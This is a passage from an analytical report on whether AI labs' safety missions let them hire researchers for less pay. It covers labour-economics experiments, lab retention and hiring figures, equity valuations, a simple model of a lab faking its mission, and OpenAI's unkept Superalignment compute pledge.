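People who are drawn to good employers might also avoid bad ones. Schneider and colleagues asked 177 Swiss students to rate how moral or immoral 20 industries were, and compared the ratings with the hourly pay of about 33,000 workers. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 15% more to workers with similar characteristics.

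The researchers had chosen the industries, so they asked research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose to choose 50 other industries. The premium fell to 7% when students rated the industries and 9% when a broader sample of the Swiss public did. The industries people thought immoral included tobacco, weapons and lending. As in Sweden, some of these industries may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality, and lending is an obvious candidate.

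Laboratory markets remove that problem. In the first experiment, 240 students named the pay they wanted for advising a stranger who had to choose among ten options, nine of which paid for a child's malaria treatment and one of which took a treatment away. The job was to recommend a harmless option in some markets, and in others to recommend the harmful one while claiming that it would save the most children. The honest job paid about 3 francs per round, and the dishonest job consistently paid roughly 1.5 to 3 francs more.

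Before the market opened, the students had played a game in which they could earn more by lying. Those who lied offered to do the dishonest job 91% of the time, compared with 62% for those who didn't. When the job was harmless, almost everyone in both groups wanted it.

A student who refused the harmful job might have been trying to protect children, because a job that nobody took did no harm. Schneider and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 354 participants, to rule this out. Each market always filled four jobs, with simulated workers doing any that people refused. Workers in the harmful job showed Americans a false statement that played down gun deaths among children, and diverted 0.60 francs of a donation from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby. They could pay 0.20 francs to divert only 0.40 francs.

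Refusing this job prevented no harm, but a person who took it could reduce the harm slightly. In other markets the job was reversed, so workers made a true statement and moved money to the gun-safety charity, and they could pay 0.20 francs to move a little more. A person who cared only about consequences should have found both jobs equally attractive, since each offered the same chance to do good at the same price.

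Students who hadn't lied in the earlier game sought the harmful job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the others. When they sought it, they asked for 1.98 francs, while the others asked for 1.13. They were also 22 percentage points less likely to end up doing it. One participant left the experiment and gave up the earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid about 0.95 francs and the good one about 0.60.

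People did not accept lower pay for a job that did good than for a neutral one, although they wanted extra money to do something bad. The more honest students were no more interested in the good job than the others.

Surprisingly, people in the experiment's harmful job paid to reduce the harm in about 34% of cases, while people in the good job paid to increase the benefit in only 17%. The more honest students were much more likely to pay for a better outcome once hired, but they tended to avoid the harmful job, so the people doing it should have been unusually callous.

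Higher wages seem to explain some of this difference, which fell to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant after Schneider and colleagues controlled for pay. People in the harmful job may also have wanted to ease their guilt, while those in the good job may have felt they had already done enough. Schneider and colleagues thought of these explanations after seeing the result, so the explanations still need testing. Still, taking a job at a lab with a bad reputation doesn't necessarily mean someone is indifferent to the harm it might do.

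### How the results compare

| Study | People studied | Effect | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Sweden's private-sector workforce | Pay 2% to 13% lower | People who stayed in green or other sectors, and low earners |
| Burbano, first experiment | 434 online workers | Requested pay 12% lower | Workers with perfect records |
| Burbano, second experiment | 79 freelancers | Bids 44% lower | No clear difference |
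| Hedblom and colleagues | 1,103 job seekers | A quarter more applicants at the same pay | Faster and more accurate workers |
| Schneider and colleagues, Swiss pay data | About 33,000 to 48,000 pay records | Pay 7% to 15% higher in less moral industries | Not measured |
| Schneider and colleagues, second experiment | 354 participants | Higher pay for harmful work, no discount for good work | People who hadn't lied for money |

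The biggest discount comes from the smallest sample, which is often a sign that the estimate is exaggerated. The Swedish estimates are smaller, and they involve real careers. Someone who earns 5% less every year gives up much more than a freelancer who bids $50 less for one job.

A good cause lowered pay in Burbano's online experiments but not in the Swiss laboratory, and trust could explain the difference. Students in the laboratory knew exactly what they would earn, so they didn't need a charitable employer to reassure them. Online workers had much less reason to feel sure of their pay. If trust does explain the difference, part of the online discount had little to do with people's values.

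The Swedish study can't show whether people value doing good or dislike doing harm, because it only compares the two kinds of work. An 8% gap could mean that recycling firms pay less than normal or that polluters pay more. If AI researchers mainly want to avoid harm, a careful lab's advantage will depend on how reckless its rivals look.

Both sets of online experiments suggest that a good cause appeals most to better workers. In Sweden too, people in green sectors have higher test scores and are three times as likely to have a degree. But Krueger and colleagues estimate that the pay gap shrinks as earnings rise, from 16% at the 5th percentile of pay to 3% at the 95th. Able people may therefore be more likely to choose a green employer without giving up a larger share of their pay.

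### Would AI researchers respond in the same way?

None of these studies included frontier AI researchers, and their estimates imply very different discounts at AI company pay levels. At Anthropic's average staff cost of about $1.3 million a year, the 44% discount from the freelance experiment would be about $570,000, and the 3% gap among highly paid Swedes would be about $40,000.

The Swedish pattern gives some reason to expect the smaller figure. A Swede at the 90th percentile earns a little over three times as much as one at the 10th, so the sacrifice varies much less across the pay scale in kronor than as a percentage. The sacrifice therefore looks more like a fixed sum than a constant share of pay. If so, a mission would matter little to people with the largest offers. The comparison is rough because the high and low earners are different people in different jobs.

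The Swedish data don't support the idea that wealth frees researchers to ignore pay. The pay gap was largest, at about 9%, among the workers with the least wealth and smaller among richer ones, although this pattern disappeared when Krueger and colleagues followed the same people over time. Few of those workers were rich enough to stop needing a salary, however, so the data are weak evidence about people with $50 million.

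A mission might also matter more in AI, because in most of these studies the employer's good deeds had little to do with the job. A company's charity donations don't make labeling an image more meaningful, whereas a safety researcher's daily work is supposed to serve the mission directly. The jump in speed on charity days suggests that people care whom their work is for.

A lab also needs far fewer people than the greenest Swedish sectors, which employ about a third of the workforce in the data and so have to pay enough to attract many people who are only mildly interested in the environment. A lab with a few hundred research posts can fill them with more committed people if enough of those people are good researchers, so its marginal hire might accept a much larger wage discount.

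The biggest difference is what people think is at stake. Suppose a researcher believes that joining a careful lab will reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. If the job pays $1 million less than another, the researcher is giving up $125 per life, which is very little by almost any standard. Someone who believed this and acted on it would take the job at nearly any wage they could live on.

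It is uncertain how many researchers reason this way. The participants in the Swiss laboratory didn't, but only a fraction of a franc was at stake, so they lost almost nothing by following their feelings. People might think harder about consequences when they are enormous. But the same reasoning could lead a researcher to join the most careless lab, if they thought they could prevent more harm there.

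Trust could also matter either less or more for leading AI researchers. They already trust Google to pay their salaries, whether or not it has a charity programme. But much of their pay at a private lab is in shares, whose value depends on managers' future decisions, so an employer that seems principled might attract even researchers with no interest in safety.

The dislike of harmful work probably carries over to AI researchers better than any particular percentage does. Schneider and colleagues mention reports that Facebook, which competed for some of the same kinds of people, struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. But most people agree that tobacco is harmful, while AI researchers disagree about which labs are dangerous. A lab that half of the field considers reckless can still hire from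 the other half, and has to pay extra only when it runs out of good researchers who don't object.

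## Whether safety draws AI researchers, and at what pay

Anthropic recruits on safety more than any other large lab. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. One of them, Benjamin Mann, explained in the interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025) that they had felt "safety wasn't the top priority" at OpenAI. By most counts, Anthropic has since hired and kept researchers better than its rivals. But it has also built leading models and made its staff rich, so its hiring record alone doesn't measure how much researchers care about safety.

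### Who stays at each lab

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers with its own software. It used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many people were still at a company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, which weakens the case that safety explains Anthropic's retention. DeepMind promises to build AI responsibly, but it has never recruited on safety in the way Anthropic does. The difference between their rates may also represent very few people. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's 80% covers people hired from 2021 to early 2023, when the company was tiny. If Anthropic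 hired 150 people in that period, the difference amounts to three people.

The 13-point gap in retention between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large to dismiss in this way. But DeepMind's retention was 11 points higher than OpenAI's without a distinctive safety mission, so something else can produce a gap of that size. One possible cause is the contracts that kept some DeepMind staff from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). If these contracts kept people from leaving, Anthropic's 80% retention is more impressive than the comparison with DeepMind suggests.

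Meta's figure is not much use here. It covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately, and many of the people who left within two years were laid off when Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023.

SignalFire also found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Some of this imbalance is probably due to the labs' sizes. If one lab has three times as many engineers as another, and everyone is equally likely to switch, three people will move to the smaller lab for each one who moves to the larger. SignalFire expected some movement towards a fashionable start-up, but found the scale striking.

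SignalFire's report attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible working, clear career paths and the popularity of its model, Claude, among developers, but not to safety. Two months later, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) gave the same retention figure but called the company's mission its strongest attraction. Nick Lewis, who recruits sales and marketing staff for Anthropic, co-wrote the article but not the report.

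Lewis said Anthropic interviews every candidate about its values and turns away even excellent people who don't care about the mission. A lab that hires only committed people will keep more of them, even if the mission never persuaded anyone to apply. But a lab needs plenty of good applicants to be this selective, so the 80% probably reflects both who wanted to join and whom Anthropic chose.

### Newer figures on hiring and departures

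The best data from 2026 come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports its findings in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Average yearly growth in these roles since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
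| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Growth doesn't seem to explain all of Anthropic's lead in arrivals per departure, though a fast-growing lab will have a high ratio even if its staff are no happier than anyone else's. Suppose Anthropic started a year with 100 of these people and grew at its average rate, to 252. With 22 arrivals per departure, it would have lost about 7 people. OpenAI, growing from 100 to 197 with 5.7 arrivals per departure, would have lost about 21. These estimates are rough because they combine a ratio from 2025 with an average growth rate since 2022. Anthropic's losses may also be lower partly because it had more new recruits, who rarely leave in their first few months.

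Another count gives Anthropic a much smaller lead. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all hiring engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them. It covered a wider range of engineers than Zeki did, but its figure for Anthropic is still hard to believe, and Zeki's is more plausible. If Anthropic had hired three people for each one it lost while growing by 152%, it would have lost 76 people in a year for every 100 it started with, which doesn't fit with keeping 80% of recruits for two years. SignalFire's next annual report (2026) gave no retention figures for individual labs.

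DeepMind's decline is a useful test of how much a stated mission matters, because its mission stayed much the same while its arrivals per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 by 2026. Five current and former employees gave Nolan explanations for the decline, none of them about safety. They cited large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to get stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before either company went public. Some also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Google's products.

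Over the previous year, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's second place suggests that safety was not the main attraction. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hiring fell from 49% to under 19%, and the two labs that gained most were Anthropic and Mistral, which is known for releasing model weights.

### Turning down Meta

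Supporters of the safety explanation often point to the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering researchers extraordinary pay. Dario Amodei said many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). He also said Anthropic would not raise anyone's pay to match an offer. The company assigns each recruit to a level with set pay and doesn't negotiate, because he thinks it unfair to pay someone ten times more than an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg picked them.

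Mann explained the refusals by saying that the best case at Meta was making money, while the best case at Anthropic was affecting the future of humanity. This is a consequentialist motive. He didn't find the choice hard, but he said it was harder for others because of their circumstances, and he didn't blame anyone who accepted.

Amodei and Mann both had an interest in presenting their staff as loyal, and neither said how many people had received offers. Mann's own feelings are weak evidence because Forbes had estimated earlier that year that all seven Anthropic co-founders, including him, were billionaires.

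Zuckerberg's memo introducing the new unit provides some independent support. Of the 11 recruits it listed, seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and that one had previously worked at Meta for 11 years. OpenAI was several times larger than Anthropic, so its staff may have been only two or three times as likely as Anthropic's to join. One recruit from Anthropic is too few for a precise estimate.

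Anthropic's policy of not matching offers also made financial sense. If it had given one engineer an extra $25 million a year and 200 colleagues at the same level had demanded the same, giving it to them would have cost $5 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. Even a company whose staff cared nothing for its mission might refuse to match offers for this reason.

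### What refusing Meta cost

Anthropic's staff also owned shares that were about to become far more valuable. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March. *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025) reported that it was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion when Amodei made his comments.

Suppose a researcher joined in March 2025 and received shares then worth $2 million, vesting over four years. The table shows the value of the whole grant over time.

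| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $2 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5.5 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $10.6 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $25 million |
| November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | $37 million |

Kahn reports the September valuation in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Anthropic itself announced the February valuation and the May one (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gives a planned price of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic set the final price at $83, which implies a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026).

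The grant grew more slowly than the valuation because part of each new valuation was money that investors had just put in. In May 2026, for example, $65 billion of the $965 billion was new money. The existing shares were worth $900 billion, up from $380 billion in February, so the share price had risen about 2.4-fold. Over the whole period, the valuation rose 24-fold and the share price about 18-fold.

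Suppose that Meta had offered this researcher $100 million over four years in the summer of 2025. At the price investors paid that September, the researcher's existing grant was worth $5.5 million. Refusing would have made financial sense only if the researcher expected the shares to rise another 18-fold. They rose less than sevenfold by the listing, which was still one of the fastest increases in value any company has had, so refusing would have cost the researcher about $63 million.

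An early employee with five times as many unvested shares would have been in a very different position. Their stake was worth about $28 million in September, so a rise of less than fourfold would have matched Meta's offer. By the listing it was worth about $183 million, and they were $83 million better off for having refused. (Only unvested shares matter in this comparison, because someone who leaves keeps the rest.)

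The refusals are therefore good evidence of commitment if they came from recent recruits with small stock grants, but not if they came from early staff with large ones. Nobody outside the companies knows which group refused, but Meta presumably made its largest offers to the most senior people, who also tended to have the most stock.

OpenAI's staff also had valuable shares, yet more of them than of Anthropic's staff left for Meta. This slightly supports the idea that Anthropic's focus on safety helps it keep researchers. But OpenAI's valuation rose by about two-thirds between March and October 2025, from $300 billion to $500 billion, while Anthropic's tripled, so a researcher who cared only about money had less reason to stay at OpenAI.

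### Whether Anthropic pays less

Anthropic's salaries show no sign that its safety mission lets it hire people for less than its rivals offer. American employers must report what they will pay foreign workers whose visas they sponsor, and Business Insider compared the filings of several labs in 2025.

| Lab | Technical staff in the filings | Average base salary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 4 | $462,500 | $450,000 to $500,000 |
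| Anthropic | 14 | $387,500 | $300,000 to $690,000 |
| OpenAI | 29 | $292,115 | $200,000 to $530,000 |

On these figures, Anthropic paid a third more than OpenAI, though OpenAI may have been hiring more junior staff. The lab that promised openness paid the most, but the filings cover only four of its people, so one hire could change that result. Job advertisements suggest that Anthropic's salaries have stayed high. In August 2026 it was offering $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

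But base salary is a small part of total pay. Stock pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about five times the average salary in its visa filings, so a lab could pay a third more in salary and still pay much less overall. Self-reported pay data include stock, but two people with identical shares in a private company may value them at prices from different months. When the price can triple in half a year, the difference between their reports can exceed any pay cut that researchers would plausibly accept for a lab's mission.

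Anthropic may have granted less stock than OpenAI, judging by its accounts. It recorded $1.1 billion in stock compensation for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $830,000 for each of its 5,300 employees. That is a little over half of OpenAI's 2025 average. The gap could be a mission discount, or it could reflect different years, a different mix of jobs or different accounting. Private companies often grant stock that employees receive only if the company goes public, and they generally don't record the cost until that happens.

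Mann also gave reason to suspect a discount when he said that $100 million over four years would be "actually pretty cheap" for someone who made Anthropic's models even slightly more efficient to run. If he is right, Anthropic was paying some of its engineers much less than they were worth to it. They may have accepted this because they cared about safety, because they expected the shares to rise, or because few of them had an offer of that size.

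A safety lab has also led a rival to offer higher pay. Nolan's 2025 article cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and at least $20 million in additional equity, to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence. That lab had no product and few chips, so its attractions were its mission, its equity and the chance to work with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI evidently thought it would take a lot of money to outweigh them. But Sutskever was one of the most admired researchers in the field, so people might have followed him to a lab whatever its mission.

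Only a comparison of offers to the same person, like Stern's, could settle the question.

### Safety work outside the labs

Researchers take a much clearer pay cut when they choose safety work in government or at a non-profit. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, advertised research jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is about $190,000, or a seventh of Anthropic's average staff cost. The general pay scale for US federal employees stopped at $195,200 that year. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has advertised research posts at roughly $250,000 to $450,000. It can compete with the labs on salary, but it has no shares to offer.

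Some of the people in these jobs could have earned more elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British institute. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, left OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. A researcher who takes the top British salary instead of Anthropic's average gives up about $1.1 million a year, or 85% of their potential pay, compared with about 3% for the highly paid Swedes in green sectors.

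Not all of that 85% is strictly a mission discount, because the jobs differ in other ways. Government researchers can influence policy and criticise a lab without worrying about their shares. Some refuse to work at any frontier lab because they think the work itself is dangerous, so they accept lower pay partly to avoid it. Others may see a year or two in government as a step towards a better job. Many junior staff have never had an offer from a lab, so they may have given up very little.

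These organisations are also small enough to fill every post with someone extremely committed, and they might struggle to recruit a thousand researchers at the same pay. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, suggested that the chance to do right by humanity might be the government's best recruiting tool, since it couldn't match private salaries. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argued that governments were still struggling to provide the technical expertise needed to oversee AI. Idealism can attract enough people to staff a small institute, but it doesn't seem to have attracted enough experts for all of that oversight.

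### What researchers say in surveys

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) replied. Around 70% thought the field should give safety research a higher priority. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

In an earlier survey, conducted in autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two leading conferences whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. They received 524 replies, a response rate of 17%. Respondents trusted scientific and international organisations most. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies but little in Facebook (now Meta).

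This fits with how much Meta had to pay in 2025, though Meta was also trying to catch up. The trust survey was done before Anthropic was founded. In both surveys, more than four-fifths of the people contacted didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Neither survey asked researchers how much pay they would give up to work at a lab they considered safer. Someone can believe that the field should do more about safety while working on something else for whoever pays best. If half of AI researchers worry about catastrophe, a safety lab has a large pool to recruit from, but we can't tell from these answers how many would join.

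### The recruits of 2026

In June 2026, two of Google's best-known researchers left within a day of each other. John Jumper went to Anthropic. He had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Nolan and Axios reported the moves but quoted neither man on his reasons.

Jumper's and Shazeer's circumstances suggest several motives besides safety. DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold team over the previous year, so Jumper may have disliked how the lab was changing. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him to Anthropic, probably in part to keep working with him. Shazeer was already rich, because Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for the deal that brought him back from his start-up. He chose a lab that many safety researchers had criticised. Both men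 joined companies that were growing quickly and expected to go public.

Amodei was reportedly worried that new recruits cared more about money than the mission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described how Anthropic tries to identify such candidates. One candidate recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI work for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would not be happy. According to Outlook Business, this candidate thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees said the question was not a regular part of hiring.

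The interview question would have been more useful in 2021, when few candidates had a reason to lie. By August 2026 a job at Anthropic could be worth millions, and Fore reports that some candidates paid more than $4,000 for private coaching. Anyone who has read about the question knows what answer Anthropic wants, so the candidate who admitted to caring about the stock may have been more honest than many who got the job.

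Interviews of this kind may still deter people who would be miserable in a company full of believers. Palazzolo wrote in *The Cult of Anthropic* that Anthropic had perhaps the most ideologically devoted staff of any model developer, and that some researchers called it "cultish". Applicants put off by this can become wealthy working at OpenAI instead.

### Safety, success or equity

The evidence that safety attracts researchers is strongest for Anthropic's first recruits. In 2021 the company had no product, and Amodei told Kahn that the founders had no idea how they would make money. People who joined then could have worked on similar models at richer companies. They may have hoped that their shares would be worth something, but they could not reasonably have expected the company to be worth $1.5 trillion.

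Safety also seems to matter a lot to safety researchers. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024 to do what Lazzaro called "basically the same job". His move is about the closest comparison of otherwise equal jobs in this market, but it involves only one person.

Safety is a less convincing explanation for the rush to join Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. The company had emphasized safety just as much in 2022, when far fewer people wanted to work there. Since then, Claude had become one of the best models in the world and the stock had become extremely valuable. The mission had stayed roughly the same, so it can't explain much of the increase in applicants unless researchers had become far more worried about AI. Some probably had, but DeepMind's staff talked about money, morale and who was winning.

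Equity can't be the whole explanation either. OpenAI's stock also made people rich, yet judging by Zeki's figures, its researchers left about three times as often as Anthropic's. Safety may explain part of that difference, along with better management, a faster-rising share price and Anthropic's habit of rejecting people who don't share its views. A reasonable guess is that safety now matters mainly to researchers choosing between labs that pay about equally well, and that a minority care about it enough that they would have come for far less pay.

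Anthropic's listing should provide better evidence of whether safety draws researchers. On the day the shares began trading, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that staff would leave. Once employees have sold enough stock to live on for the rest of their lives, money will be a weaker reason to stay. If the early staff remain after their last grants have vested, they probably like the work or believe in it. If they leave to do safety research at non-profits, that would be even better evidence that they meant what they said about safety.

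## Whether a lab can keep the benefit without delivering the mission

A mission attracts researchers only if they believe in it, but outsiders can't easily check whether a lab is keeping its promises. The workers in Burbano's first experiment asked for less pay from a charitable employer that didn't exist. Pretending is riskier for a frontier lab, which has to convince people for years while its own staff watch what it does, but it could still cost less than delivering the mission.

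### A small model of faking

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a lab saves D dollars a year, through lower pay or better recruits, when researchers believe it will deliver its mission, and that delivering it costs c dollars a year. A lab that only pretends to deliver the mission avoids c, but each year someone exposes it with probability q, and it then loses D for good. The lab values a dollar next year at d dollars today, where d is the discount factor, so if d is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents now.

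A lab that delivers gains D − c every year, which is worth this much in total:

(D − c) / (1 − d)

A lab that pretends gains D this year. With probability 1 − q, nobody exposes it, and it starts the next year in the same position. If V is the total value of pretending, then V = D + d(1 − q)V, so:

V = D / (1 − d + dq)

Comparing the two values shows that delivery pays when:

c ≤ D · dq / (1 − d + dq)

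If the mission saves $100 million a year, d is 0.9 and q is 0.2, pretending is worth about $357 million. Delivering is worth $500 million if it costs $50 million a year, but only $300 million if it costs $70 million. Delivering is worth more than pretending if it costs less than about $64 million a year.

| Discount factor (d) | Yearly chance of exposure (q) | Most that delivery can cost, as a share of D |
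|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% |

Secrecy makes pretending more worthwhile because it lowers q. An openness mission is hard to fake for long, since anyone can see whether a lab has released its weights or published its methods. Safety is much harder to check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) says that a good reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talent. It also says that companies can have good reasons to keep safety research unpublished, for example because it would help attackers. An outsider who counts published papers could therefore mistake a careful lab for a careless one, or the reverse.

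A lab also has more reason to pretend to pursue its mission when its managers are planning for only a few years. If they expect AI to do most of the lab's research within two years, they have little reason to protect its reputation among human researchers after that.

A lab that is exposed might also lose less than all of D. Staff with unvested shares may stay, and researchers disappointed in one lab may find the others no better. If the lab loses only half of D, the percentages in the table also halve. And if every lab drops the same promise, none loses researchers to a rival that kept it.

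The model's biggest omission is that some leaders believe in their missions and would deliver them even at a loss. It also leaves out labs that deliver only part of what they promised, and honest labs that critics wrongly accuse of faking. Finally, it holds c constant, although keeping a promise to delay dangerous products costs a lab little before it has any products and a great deal once they earn billions.

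At a large lab, the savings on pay may be too small to justify spending much on delivering the mission. Anthropic's staff costs are running at about $6.8 billion a year. If its mission lowers pay by 10%, which is a guess, it saves around $760 million a year. Using the most favourable of the safety figures above, 64%, it should spend up to about $490 million of that on delivery. At $6.6 million of revenue per employee, that is about five days' revenue. Better recruits could be worth much more than the savings on pay, but a lab that gives up months of sales for safety probably has reasons besides pay and recruitment.

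### Pay after bad news

In their Swedish study of green employers, Krueger and colleagues also tested what happens to pay when a firm's reputation gets worse. They used data from RepRisk, a company that searches thousands of news and other sources for reports of environmental, social or governance problems. RepRisk gives each firm a score from 0 to 100. The score rises with bad news, especially if the news is serious and widely read, and falls back to zero over two years if no more comes out.

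Researchers used data from 2008 to 2015 to compare years in which a firm's score rose with other years. Earnings at the same firm were about 1.5% higher in the bad years. When they followed the same workers instead, the difference was 1.9%. Controlling for the firm's productivity barely changed the results, which counts against the idea that firms were simply polluting more and sharing the profits.

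This fits the theory that a firm with a worse reputation has to pay more. But the earnings include bonuses, and a scandal creates extra work, so some of the money may have been overtime or payments to stop key people from leaving. Krueger and colleagues raise this possibility and don't treat the result as decisive.

The test also covers every firm with bad news, whether or not it had claimed to be virtuous. Workers might punish a hypocrite more harshly than a firm that never promised anything. And because the test covers only the year of the news, it can't show whether a firm loses the benefit permanently, as assumed in the model, or regains it once people forget.

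If the 1.5% figure also applied to Anthropic, a scandal would add about $100 million a year to its staff costs, which a company that size could easily afford.

### When a good cause looks like a tool

Employers can lose some of the benefit of a good cause even when they do support it. John List, who also worked on the consulting-firm experiment, and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to transcribe images. They paid part of the wage in advance to tempt workers to cheat. Workers could do so by keeping the money without doing the work, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable.

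Workers who read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes were 20% more likely to cheat, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. When the message said the donation was on behalf of the workers, the number of cheats was 30% higher than in the group that read about no donation. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good then allow themselves to do something bad.

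In a second experiment, researchers cut some workers' pay and gave the money to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when 5% of the wage went to charity and by 53% when 29% did. This resembles a lab that pays below the market rate because of its mission, but people may have cheated simply because they were earning less.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite. They hired online workers to make market research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who had read about the employer's good deeds misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, a slightly larger reduction than the 0.54 from making workers sign an honour code. Reading about the good deeds didn't reduce false claims for bonuses, however. Burbano and Chiles also pointed out that List and Momeni's main result was statistically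 significant only when the message gave workers credit for the donation.

Labs often give their staff this kind of credit by telling them that their work will decide how AI turns out. If moral licensing also happens in labs, researchers at a lab with a mission might feel entitled to cut corners. But behavior during a few minutes of transcription is weak evidence for that, and Burbano and Chiles's experiment used a more typical message.

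Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier tested whether people punish an employer for having selfish motives, which neither of the other experiments did. They paid 3,000 online workers $1.50 each to write three advertising slogans for an Italian drug distributor, then asked for three more. They offered half of the workers $0.75 and told the other half about a donation to Doctors Without Borders. In each half, the money or donation depended on doing the extra work for some workers and was unconditional for the rest.

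*The Catch-22 of CSR* (Kurczy, 2018) reports that making the donation depend on the extra work lowered the share of people who did the work by 5 percentage points. Offering workers money on the same terms raised the share by 11 points, according to *Employer Altruism Might Backfire If Employees Don’t Buy It* in The NonProfit Times. Effort fell further when the company explained that its good works were profitable. People outside the experiment also expected an employer that used donations in this way to treat its staff worse.

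The charity got its money whether the employer's motives were pure or selfish, so workers were reacting to the motive. A lab could therefore do real safety work and still lose some of the benefit if its staff decided it was doing that work to attract recruits. The slogan work was a one-off job for an unfamiliar company, and a researcher who has seen a lab delay a product may be more forgiving. Still, it seems unwise for a lab to tell recruits how much money it saves because of its ideals.

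### OpenAI's promises

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which had about 25 other members by the following spring.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

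The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the 20% in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it closed the team. The pledge also covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI started with 100 units and doubled its supply each year, 5 units a year would be 5% of the total in the first year and under 1% in the fourth.

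OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Altman and Brockman thanked him and said OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI later told US senators that it was still keeping the 20% commitment, and Altman described it as covering safety work across the whole company. A commitment that broad is much easier to keep, because testing a product before release can count towards it.

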